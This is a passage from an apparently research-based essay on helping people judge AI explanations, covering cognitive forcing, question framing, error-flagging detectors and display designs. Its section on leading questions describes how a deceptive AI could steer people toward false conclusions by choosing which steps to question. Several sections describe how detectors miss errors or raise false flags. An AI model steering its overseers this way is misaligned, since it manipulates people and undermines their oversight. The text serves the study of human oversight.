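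A gentler form of forcing leaves part of the explanation for the judge to work out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Each participant received an AI suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The extra effort apparently helped people less than the missing information would have. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. The abstract reports no separate result for correct suggestions, so it is unclear whether either kind of explanation led people to reject more of them.

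*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* pointed out that nobody had explored how forcing steps would affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) then tested three such steps on 373 people who assessed the risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three reduced the bias that the AI introduced into people's decisions, and the failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition. The summary does not separate correct from incorrect advice. Bias also differs from overreliance, because it is a consistent lean in people's decisions and not the number of errors they accept.

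Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a forcing step in conversations where a chatbot steered people towards particular choices. Participants with no protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received a warning at the time followed 53.7%, and those who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%. With 30 people in each group, the 63.0% figure did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the written reply may have been harmless or may have undone about half of the warning's benefit. The compliance score covers only manipulative recommendations, so it does not measure whether people's willingness to follow good advice changed.

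### Ignorance or inattention?

One explanation for these weak results is that reflection helps only a judge who already knows enough to find the error. A 30-second wait, for example, would not have let the high school graduates in Palod and colleagues' trial solve engineering entrance problems.

For the answer-first step, a short calculation shows how much knowledge matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the judge is right a fraction q of the time on her own, and the AI a fraction a, then when they disagree the chance that the AI is the one who is wrong is:

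(1 − a) × q / [(1 − a) × q + a × (1 − q)]

| Judge right on her own | AI wrong when they agree | AI wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 18% | 33% |
| 75% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | 75% |

A judge who is guessing learns nothing from disagreeing with the AI. If she is right 60% of the time, a disagreement is a good reason to check, but if she can't check, she should still go with the AI, which is right in two out of three disagreements. She should back her own answer only if she is more accurate than the AI. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in about 38% of disputed cases, compared with 23% of all cases, so people's own answers carried some information, but people rejected more advice than that information justified.

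The rival explanation is that many errors come from inattention, and the 2021 experiment supports it well. People working without an AI found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong, but people shown the AI's wrong suggestion found it on only 8%. Ignorance of food cannot explain that 41-point gap, because the people assigned to work alone knew enough to answer. Forcing recovered 19 of those points, a little under half. People got the other 51% of answers wrong even without an AI, so those errors are closer to the kind that no amount of reflection could have fixed.

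Experts can lose their good judgement in the same way. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. They showed no bias when they worked alone, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI phrased the same advice as a description instead of an instruction. This suggests that the wording of advice can matter more than expertise, and changing the wording may help in psychiatry, where forcing failed.

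If inattention is the problem, paying people for correct answers should help. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, tested this with his colleague Nave. He told PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that people often let AI structure their thoughts. According to Shimabukuro (2026), incentives raised the rate at which people overrode faulty AI answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, though an AI assistant partly wrote that essay, so it needs some caution. Since money can't teach anyone the answer, at least some people had not been trying. But the incentives came with feedback, which can reveal that an AI is unreliable. Even then, people were 44 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong. That gap does not show whether they also became more likely to reject correct answers.

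Vasconcelos and colleagues theorised that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, so "inattention" may be too harsh a word for overreliance. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes their experiments, in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations written as turn-by-turn directions, which are tedious to follow through a maze, did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Across five studies with 731 participants, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone.

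This would explain much of the pattern in the forcing studies. A compulsory wait makes it harder to accept an answer quickly, but it doesn't make the answer easier to check. Full explanations worked better than partial ones in de Jong and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a complete solution is easier to verify. A judge who doesn't know enough to answer and has no practical way to check will gain little from the extra time, though she may become more suspicious of everything the AI tells her.

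Both explanations are probably right about different errors, and forcing should work best on questions that judges could have answered themselves. Buçinca and colleagues propose using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is. That would annoy people less and avoid needless doubt about most of the AI's correct advice. However, a deceptive explanation often comes from an AI that is confident and wrong, and a system that relied on the AI's own uncertainty would not use forcing in those cases.

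## AI that asks questions instead of stating conclusions

With question framing, the AI asks the judge whether a particular step in the reasoning holds. This guides what she thinks about, whereas a compulsory wait only gives her time to think.

### From a verdict to a question

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces an argument from the main experiment on this method. The argument is roughly that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. An AI that has checked this argument could respond with a verdict, an explanation or a question, as shown below. The question comes from the experiment, slightly reworded, and the other two responses are illustrations.

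| Feedback | Wording |
|---|---|
| Verdict | This argument is invalid. |
| Causal explanation | This argument is invalid because the failure of one bill does not show that every other government action would fail. |
| Question | If one British bill did not bring equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action could? |

The judge can accept the verdict or the causal explanation without examining the argument. The question contains nearly the same information as the explanation but leaves out the last step. To answer it, she has to work out what assumption would connect one bill to all government action. Only a very broad one would, namely that whatever happened to this bill would happen to any other policy. Once she puts that into words, she can easily see that it is false.

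The proposed mechanism is self-explanation. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) summarises research showing that students who explain material to themselves understand it better, and solve problems better, than students who receive it passively. Putting their reasoning into words prompts them to notice gaps and supply missing inferences. A judge who finds a gap this way also has her own reason for rejecting the argument, so she doesn't have to take the AI's word for it.

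Another possible explanation is that judges take the question as a hint that the argument is bad. In ordinary conversation, "does it follow that...?" often implies that it doesn't. Judges who hear it that way can reject the argument without explaining anything to themselves.

These two explanations predict different results for sound arguments. A judge who looks for the connection in a sound argument should find it, so self-explanation should help her accept sound arguments as well as reject flawed ones. If she is only responding to a hint of disapproval, she will reject more of both.

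### The 2023 experiment

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The published abstract lists 204 participants, while the project page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210. The experiment compared no feedback, an AI recommendation with a causal explanation, and a question. The system produced each question by rewording the information relevant to its own classification of the statement.

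People who received questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than people in either of the other conditions. Neither the abstract nor the project page gives accuracy rates or an effect size, so the improvement could be large or small. They also give no result for valid statements. The paper's title claims better "logical discernment", but people could have recognised more flawed statements just because they became more suspicious in general, as with Defence A in the earlier invented example.

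The abstract describes the AI that gave causal explanations as "always correct", so it is surprising that people given questions did better. Anyone who accepted all of that AI's verdicts would have had a perfect score, so people given explanations must have overruled or ignored some correct ones. This underreliance resembles the way people in Berger and colleagues' data held on to their own answers. Questions may avoid some of that resistance because they don't give people a verdict to reject.

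The same comparison is evidence against the idea that the questions worked only as hints. Telling people outright that an argument is invalid, and why, should be a stronger hint than asking a question. Self-explanation, or at least a lack of resistance, fits the result better.

The AI in the experiment was always correct, so participants never had to reject false reasoning from the AI itself. Danry and colleagues showed that a reliable AI can help people judge arguments from other sources. Microsoft recommends placing such questions alongside generative AI output, where they could reduce overreliance. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. In the same guidance, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

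The questions also made people want to check information against additional sources more. This is odd for a test of logic, because no outside source can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Perhaps the questions made people consider whether the statements were true as well as valid, or just made them less sure of themselves. People who want to check may not actually do so, but this could still be the more valuable effect for someone judging an AI's answer, because many errors can only be found by looking something up.

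### When the right answer misleads

Participants in the 2023 experiment had to decide whether a conclusion followed logically. But someone judging an AI's answer has to decide whether the conclusion is true, and a question about the logic can mislead her even if she answers it correctly.

The true headline about Biden's visit to US troops in Poland, from the later headline experiment, shows how this could happen. Turned into questions, the honest explanation and then the deceptive one might read:

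- If Biden was in Poland in March, does it follow that he visited US troops there?
- If Biden has never visited US troops in Poland, does it follow that the headline is false?

The correct answer is no for the honest explanation and yes for the deceptive one, so a judge who relied on these answers would reject the honest explanation and accept the deceptive one. She would have correctly judged whether each explanation was logically valid without considering whether it was true.

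The Equality Bill question has a similar weakness. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment took place. Someone could therefore answer the question correctly and still believe that Parliament had repealed the Act.

An AI could instead ask about the premise, for example "What evidence is there that Biden never visited troops in Poland?" This would point the judge towards the error, but she would need a source to answer the question. Self-explanation can help her work out a missing inference, but it can't give her a fact she doesn't know.

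The wording of a question also sets a standard of proof. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates question framing by turning the statement that a patient has the flu because of a headache into a question about whether flu follows from a headache. In an earlier version of the paper, *Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025), the question is whether a symptom "necessarily" means the patient has the condition.

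"No" is a useful answer when the only symptom is a headache. But the answer would still be "no" for a patient with a fever, a cough and aching muscles in the middle of an epidemic, because symptoms rarely guarantee a diagnosis. Most inductive reasoning also supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. If the judge rejects a conclusion whenever the answer is "no", this wording will make her reject many correct ones. It would be better to ask how likely flu is given these symptoms, and what else could cause them.

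### What the questioner has to know

The Equality Bill question helps the judge more than it seems to, because the contrast between "one bill" and "other government action" points to the fault, a generalisation from a single case. A system that had not found the fault would have been unlikely to use those words.

A system with no information about the fault could still generate a question from a template such as "If the premise is true, does the conclusion follow?" Here, the question would be whether the repeal of the 2010 Equality Bill shows that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity. That question is also fair, but the judge has to notice on her own that one bill is a small sample.

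A designer could attach template questions to every step of an AI's reasoning, right or wrong. No program would have to find the errors first, and the judge could not tell from the presence of a question whether a step was sound. The drawback is that the judge would have to answer many questions about sound steps. Targeted questions would save that effort, but only if the system that writes them can find the errors.

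The questions in the 2023 experiment came from a system with access to the correct classifications, so the experiment tested the question format, not a checker that can make mistakes. It is unknown how much of the gain came from the question format and how much from the clue in each question. Researchers could test this by giving some judges template questions and others targeted questions about the same arguments.

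Critical Inker, a prototype writing tool by Hugenroth and colleagues, uses a language model to find the claims and premises in an essay and then judge separately whether each premise, if true, supports its claim. On 100 premise-and-conclusion pairs adapted from an existing dataset, the model they chose, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged validity correctly 87% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was correct 93% of the time.

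The researchers take this as a sign that the tool will miss few flaws, but an overall accuracy rate does not show how the errors divide between missed flaws and false alarms. Suppose that the two are equally likely, so that the checker is right about 87% of flawed links and 87% of sound ones. The share of questions that concern sound reasoning then depends on how common flaws are:

| Flawed links per 100 | Questions about flawed links | Questions about sound links | Share that are needless |
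|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.5 | 6.5 | 13% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 37% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 57% |

At 93% accuracy, the share of needless questions in the last row falls to 40%. Both models are old, and current ones may well do better. But a deceptive explanation from a strong model will also have subtler flaws than those in this test's pairs. And when flaws are rare, even a good checker will ask many questions about sound reasoning.

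### Critiques, Socratic questions and a writing tutor

The provocations in "It makes you think" by Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) are short critiques that point out risks, biases and limitations in an AI's suggestions, or propose alternatives. Like questions, they are meant to prompt people to examine the AI's output, but they are worded as plain warnings.

The researchers tested these provocations on shortlisting, such as choosing which job applicants to interview. The AI proposed factors for ranking the candidates, each with a provocation of at most two sentences. For example, if the AI suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, a provocation might warn that this would count against people who had changed careers. Part of the design's appeal is that it needs no error detector, because it critiques every suggestion, good or bad.

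Drosos and colleagues studied 24 people, only some of whom saw provocations, and found that provocations can prompt critical thinking, including thinking about one's own thinking. How people experienced them depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether they could act on the critique. For example, a warning that a factor may be biased is of little use to someone comparing candidates with no other information about them.

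Fischer and colleagues start from a different problem, which is deciding what to ask. They combined a classification of Socratic questions, which teachers use to probe students' reasoning, with a bank of questions that people commonly have about AI systems. The result is ten types of question for professionals who receive machine recommendations. The examples here are for a doctor and mostly adapt cases from the paper:

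| What the question concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did this patient have earlier back surgery, and on which part of the spine? |
| Relevance of the data | Does the factor that most influenced the recommendation matter for this patient? |
| Dataset | Did the system learn about heart disease mostly from men? |
| Structure of the recommendation | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
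| Alternatives | Could another disease explain the same symptoms? |
| The doctor's assumptions | Am I expecting this diagnosis because I have seen it all day? |
| Preferences of those affected | Would the patient rather avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | What harm could this treatment cause? |
| Possible changes | Would giving up smoking first make surgery more likely to succeed? |
| Model behaviour | If the system treats patients over 50 differently, is its advice right for someone aged 48? |

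The questions in the 2023 experiment belong to only one of these types, the structure of the recommendation. Several of the other types address faults that a question about logic would miss. For example, a recommendation can follow logically from the patient's data and still be wrong because the data are incomplete or the system was trained on data from the wrong population.

With Critical Inker, the user writes an argumentative essay without interruption and then asks for an analysis. In one version, the tool marks logical flaws in red and explains them. In the other, a chatbot asks about one flaw at a time, referring to the writer's own claims and reasons. Hugenroth and colleagues instructed the chatbot not to give away the answer, and it adds a reminder to the text only after the writer has put the problem into words. The chatbot version is the most literal use of self-explanation among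 these designs, although writers examine their own arguments, not an AI's.

A related project, *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), trains people in advance by using Socratic questioning to teach them about fallacies.

### Better judgement or a feeling of thinking harder?

Of these studies, only the 2023 experiment reports a gain in accuracy. The others mostly record what people said about the experience.

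Drosos and colleagues used a self-assessment questionnaire and state that their main contribution is an understanding of how people experience provocations. A questionnaire is a reasonable choice because a shortlist of job applicants seldom has a single correct answer to score against. But without such scoring, the study cannot show whether people rejected more of the AI's bad suggestions, or whether they also rejected more of its good ones.

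Of the seven participants in the Critical Inker pilot, four used the chatbot and three used the marked-up text. One chatbot user said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Users of the marked-up text liked how clearly it showed errors, though one found the display complex. The pilot did not measure whether either version improved users' reasoning.

*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a tool that highlights fallacious content in online texts, suggests queries for investigating it, and poses deeper questions. The 18 users were more attentive to the content and found the questions thought-provoking, but some disliked the tool because it did not suit their goals or their way of thinking. The paper also discusses the possibility that the tool could backfire.

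Fischer and colleagues discussed their question types informally with an orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and three education researchers, and presented the work to a research group. The experts expected the questions to be useful. The paper does not test whether the questions improve decisions, and leaves that to future work.

People's impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. The doctors valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions, but their diagnoses were barely more accurate. That added confidence could be harmful if it makes doctors less likely to ask for a second opinion.

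Fischer and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is too narrow a measure, because it does not show how people reached a decision or whether they considered alternatives. They suggest developing a self-report scale to cover the whole process. The scale would help explain why a question works, but it could not show whether it works, for the same reason that ratings of trust could not in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals.

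The evidence that questions can improve thinking is better in education. Drosos and colleagues describe research by Salomon in which students periodically had to answer questions such as what image they had formed from a text. Their reading comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted. But understanding a text is different from detecting a false one, and no AI was offering those students a conclusion.

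### Time, repetition and needless doubt

Questions take time to answer and can interrupt work that was going well. Fischer and colleagues accept some extra mental effort as unavoidable, because a question that took no effort would not make anyone reflect. The surgeon and researcher they consulted said that questions should help and not irritate. Drosos and colleagues kept the reading short by limiting provocations to two sentences, but a chatbot that works through an essay one flaw at a time will take longer the more flaws there are.

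Some questions cover points that the text or the judge has already settled. One Critical Inker user complained that the chatbot asked a question that the next few sentences answered, although arguing with it did encourage the user to develop the point. Experts may have this problem more often. When Fischer and colleagues showed their sample questions to education researchers, one said that teachers already ask themselves very similar questions. For such teachers, the list may work better as an occasional check for gaps than as a routine for every decision.

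A more serious problem is that a question can make someone abandon sound reasoning. She may conclude that a correct step is wrong because she can't explain why it holds. Or she may assume that the AI asked because something was wrong, as people naturally would if it usually asks about errors. A chatbot that waits for the writer to name a flaw could make this worse, because it would pressure her to find fault with a sound argument.

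No experiment seems to have directly tested how often people reject an AI's sound reasoning after questions are raised about it. The 2023 experiment comes closest because its participants had to tell valid statements from invalid ones, but the reported gain covers only the invalid ones. The missing figure matters because any increase in the rejection of valid reasoning would offset that gain. By the break-even formula, if questions increased the rejection of false reasoning by 15 percentage points and of correct reasoning by five, they would improve overall accuracy only when more than a quarter of the AI's reasoning was false.

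Another drawback of replacing verdicts with questions is that people lose the AI's helpful correct verdicts along with its misleading wrong ones. If the AI is usually right, a judge who cannot answer its question may do better when told the verdict.

### Leading questions

A question can also steer the judge towards a false conclusion. Suppose a system were used to discredit the true headline that Biden's approval ratings had fallen in a new poll. It could ask who paid for the poll, and whether they stood to gain from a bad result. Neither question contains a false claim, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. The judge would conclude for herself that the headline was false, and she might hold that belief more firmly because it felt like her own.

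The system could also choose which steps to ask about. If it questioned only the evidence against its false position, it could appear to encourage critical thinking while leading people to scrutinise only what is true. Fischer and colleagues recognise that questions can lead people towards undesirable decisions, and the later headline study includes a similar warning. But no experiment appears to have compared deceptive questions with the same content stated outright. The questions might be more persuasive because people reach the conclusion themselves, or less persuasive because people can reach a different one.

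Until someone runs that experiment, it matters who writes the questions. Fischer and colleagues recommend that designers write them with experts in the field rather than use large language models, whose questions may be irrelevant or unreliable. Fixing the questions in advance would also give a deceptive AI less opportunity to steer the judge. But questions fixed in advance have to be general, and Hugenroth and colleagues argue that a question works best when it refers to a specific claim and the specific reason for it. Designers can't write such questions before the AI has written its argument. One compromise is for the interface to insert the AI's own premises and conclusions into a fixed template, and to do this for every step so that the AI cannot choose which steps the judge examines.

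## Marking errors in written machine reasoning

With question framing, the judge still has to find the error herself, whereas a flagging system marks the passage where the error seems to be. Flags can help with errors that reflection would never uncover, but they, like the reasoning itself, may be wrong.

### From an explanation to a flag

A flagging system usually works in four steps. The first is to split the explanation into claims small enough to check one at a time. The vaccine story might become:

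1. Vaccine makers use freeze-drying and chromatography.
2. Both processes emit carbon monoxide.
3. These emissions worsen the climate.
4. Vaccine production is therefore the leading cause of the climate crisis.

The second step is to check each claim against documents, another model's knowledge, or other answers to the same question. In a simple version, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026, *Justified or Just Convincing?*) extract the claims from an explanation and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each one correct, incorrect or not verifiable. They then rewrite the explanation with a note beside every flagged claim.

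A fact-checker like this could accept the first claim and flag the second. The fourth is harder because the error is in the step from "worsen" to "leading cause", so the system has to check whether one claim follows from another as well as whether each is true. An omitted premise is even harder to catch because it isn't in the text.

Third, the designer sets a threshold for how doubtful a claim must be to get a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound claims, and these false flags add up over a long explanation. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, an explanation with ten sound claims has a 40% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even at 1% per claim, the chance is about 10%.

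Flagging only what the AI was unsure of can miss many errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's confidence on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so a confidence threshold would have left many of them unflagged.

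The last step is to show the flag, with or without a reason. A bare underline shows the judge where to look, but if she finds nothing wrong there, she still has to decide whether to trust the flag. A reason gives her something to check, which for the second claim could be that no source reports significant carbon monoxide from freeze-drying. But when the flag is a mistake, a fluent reason for it is itself a deceptive explanation.

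### When the flags are wrong

False flags lead to underreliance, and a judge who sees many of them may also start to ignore flags, including the correct ones.

If a flagging system misses an error, that error can do more harm than it would have done without the system. When some passages are flagged, the judge may assume that the system has checked and approved the rest. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect. She may then read an unflagged error less carefully than she would have if nothing were flagged.

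Two earlier studies of this method, both from 2024, used models that are now well out of date. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also invented bugs, which could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. This suggests that people can reject false flags if they are given reasons and know the subject.

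In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed ordinary readers political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. These fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but human-written fact-checks did. Readers believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labelled them false. They believed false headlines more when ChatGPT's fact-check was uncertain, apparently because they took the lack of a clear "false" as implied approval. The "decrease" in the paper's title refers to these cases, not to the average effect.

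Newer detectors are much better at finding some kinds of error, and researchers have begun to report which kinds the detectors miss. Researchers have also recently tested displays that help people check the reasoning without an error detector.

### Which errors are hardest to find?

*Critical or Compliant?* gives the fullest comparison of people and models. The researchers started with sound explanations of moral judgements, each about a picture and a short description of a situation. They planted one of three kinds of error in some of the explanations. An omission removed a necessary step, a contradiction reversed something the explanation had already claimed, and a hallucination added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

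Each of the 800 participants read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same question. The table shows how often each group reported an error when there was one:

| Planted error | People | AI models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
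| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. Their d′ was therefore about 0.75 for omissions, compared with about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations.

Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, an omission leaves no text to point to. People also leave out premises that everyone accepts when they argue, so some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, and they may sometimes have been right. A detector that flagged every unstated premise would also flag most good reasoning.

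Running the detector several times does not solve the problem. The researchers repeated the test five times on 50 explanations of each kind. The detector identified contradictions every time and hallucinations 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. Even flagging everything it found in at least one of the five attempts would have missed 58% of the omissions.

Changing the instructions made a large difference:

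| What the model had to look for | Clean reasoning flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| The three error types, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, with special attention to missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Adding definitions more than doubled the detection of omissions without increasing false flags. With an extra instruction about missing premises, the detector found 11% more of the omissions but flagged half of all clean explanations. This instruction seems to have made the detector worse overall, although the researchers describe the result as a trade between catching errors and avoiding false flags. The detector became less able to distinguish omissions from clean explanations (d′ fell from about 1.65 to 1.28) and worse at finding the other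 two kinds of error. Even the 20% false-flag rate without this instruction is high if most of the AI's reasoning is sound.

The judges from the earlier invented example show how much this matters. On their own, they reject 60% of false reasoning and 20% of correct reasoning. Suppose that all the errors are omissions, that these judges reject everything with a flag, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The weaker detector here has the first set of instructions and the better one has the second:

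| | Rejects false | Rejects correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Weaker detector, judge still checks unflagged reasoning | 72% | 36% | 36 points |
| Weaker detector, judge accepts anything unflagged | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Better detector, judge still checks unflagged reasoning | 92% | 36% | 56 points |
| Better detector, judge accepts anything unflagged | 79% | 20% | 59 points |

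The weaker detector makes the judges worse overall. If they treat unflagged reasoning as approved, they catch about half as many errors as they did without flags. The better detector improves their overall performance whether they treat unflagged reasoning as approved or keep checking it themselves. But if they keep checking, their false alarms add to the detector's, and they reject more than a third of the correct reasoning.

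To see what errors a real system might meet, the researchers also labelled explanations that the six models had written without planted errors, and omissions were the most common fault. These labels should be read with some caution. In a check on GPT-5.2, the labelling model found an error in 23% of explanations, but with the same instructions it had flagged 20% of reasoning known to be clean. Most of the 23% could therefore be false flags, although human reviewers who examined a sample of the main set of labels reached high agreement.

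People themselves reported an error in 4% of the clean explanations that reached the right verdict and 27% of those that reached the wrong one. Some of the 27% may have been real errors rather than false alarms. A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so an explanation that looked clean but reached the wrong verdict may well have had a fault other than the three planted kinds.

People also reported errors in fewer of the explanations with confident phrases such as "it is evident that" (40.5%) than of the neutral (47.0%) or hedged ones (50.4%). These percentages must include explanations without errors, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. The paper describes the difference as a drop in error detection, but confident wording may just make people less willing to report errors, whether or not the explanation contains any.

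### Highlighting the facts behind an answer

Some displays help the judge check the reasoning without marking errors. In a highlighted chain of thought, the AI repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the places in its answer where it uses them. The screen shows each fact and its uses in matching colours. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) expected the highlighting to make answers faster and easier to verify.

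They asked 63 students to judge AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them:

| | Highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

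The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. Students also became somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (their pooled d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14). The 17-point loss on wrong answers is probably real, but the six-point gain on right answers could easily be chance, judging by the published spreads and assuming two groups of similar size.

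A highlight shows that a number in the answer came from the question, but not that the AI used it correctly. For example, an answer can copy every number accurately and then multiply where it should have added. Students may have taken the matching colours as a sign that somebody had checked the calculation.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI answers are usually right, so highlights should still improve accuracy overall. Their figures support this if the AI is wrong less than about 25% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, highlights would raise accuracy by about three percentage points. That benefit would disappear if accepting a wrong answer were about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

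Asking for the tags also made the AI models more accurate, by two to three percentage points on average in most kinds of task. A designer can keep this benefit without misleading the judge by removing the tags before showing the answer, as the researchers did for the plain-text group.

### Showing one step at a time

Interactive displays can change the layout of the reasoning as well as its colours. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such displays with 125 students, who checked solutions to school maths problems. The first showed the reasoning as text, one step at a time, with a summary of the problem beside it. The second laid the steps out like lines of computer code, and the third drew them as a diagram with arrows from each value to the next. All three kept each variable in the same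 colour throughout and let students move back and forth through the solution. A fourth group read ordinary text.

| Display | Correct judgements | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays led to significantly more correct judgements than ordinary text. No two displays differed significantly in time taken. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the pairwise comparisons are a better guide.

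The main weakness is that 90% of the solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. The judgement scores alone therefore can't show whether students got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones or just became more likely to call any solution wrong.

The faulty-step scores are better evidence because each solution had four to seven steps, so a student who was merely suspicious would seldom guess the right one. The diagram's 19-point advantage suggests that it helped students find errors. Each student saw only one correct solution, so it is unknown whether any of the displays made students reject correct solutions more often.

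These displays may have worked where highlights failed because they made students follow the calculation instead of just seeing where its numbers came from. The task also suited the displays, because university students can do school maths and mainly needed help with attention and effort. A diagram would be less useful to a judge who could not check its steps.

### Explanations and probabilities on the LSAT

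Like school maths problems, LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, but they are harder. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions each and paid them for correct answers. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Students saw its answer alone, with its own explanation, with a human expert's explanation, or with the probability it assigned to each option.

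| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students did better on both kinds of question when they saw the AI's explanations, the only form of help that raised their scores above the 60% they would have got by always copying the AI. By contrast, the deceptive explanations in the headline experiment made beliefs less accurate. On an LSAT question, readers can check each step of an explanation against the passage, so a bad argument for a wrong answer may show them where the AI went wrong. With a claim about who visited Poland, they have no passage to check, and a valid argument can start from a false premise.

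The result is promising but needs repeating. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from wrong answers, so at least one is probably a mistake. Even with AI explanations, students failed to find the right answer on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

The advantage also disappeared in a similar experiment with 100 students and visual puzzles. Students who saw AI explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between the displays were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The probabilities came from a different model and were spread more widely over the options, so they may have been more informative than the near-certain ones from ChatGPT-5 on the LSAT.

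Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have done on the puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been correct 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. The researchers applied the rule afterwards to the same data, so the result shows only that a confidence threshold can work when the confidence is informative.

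### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

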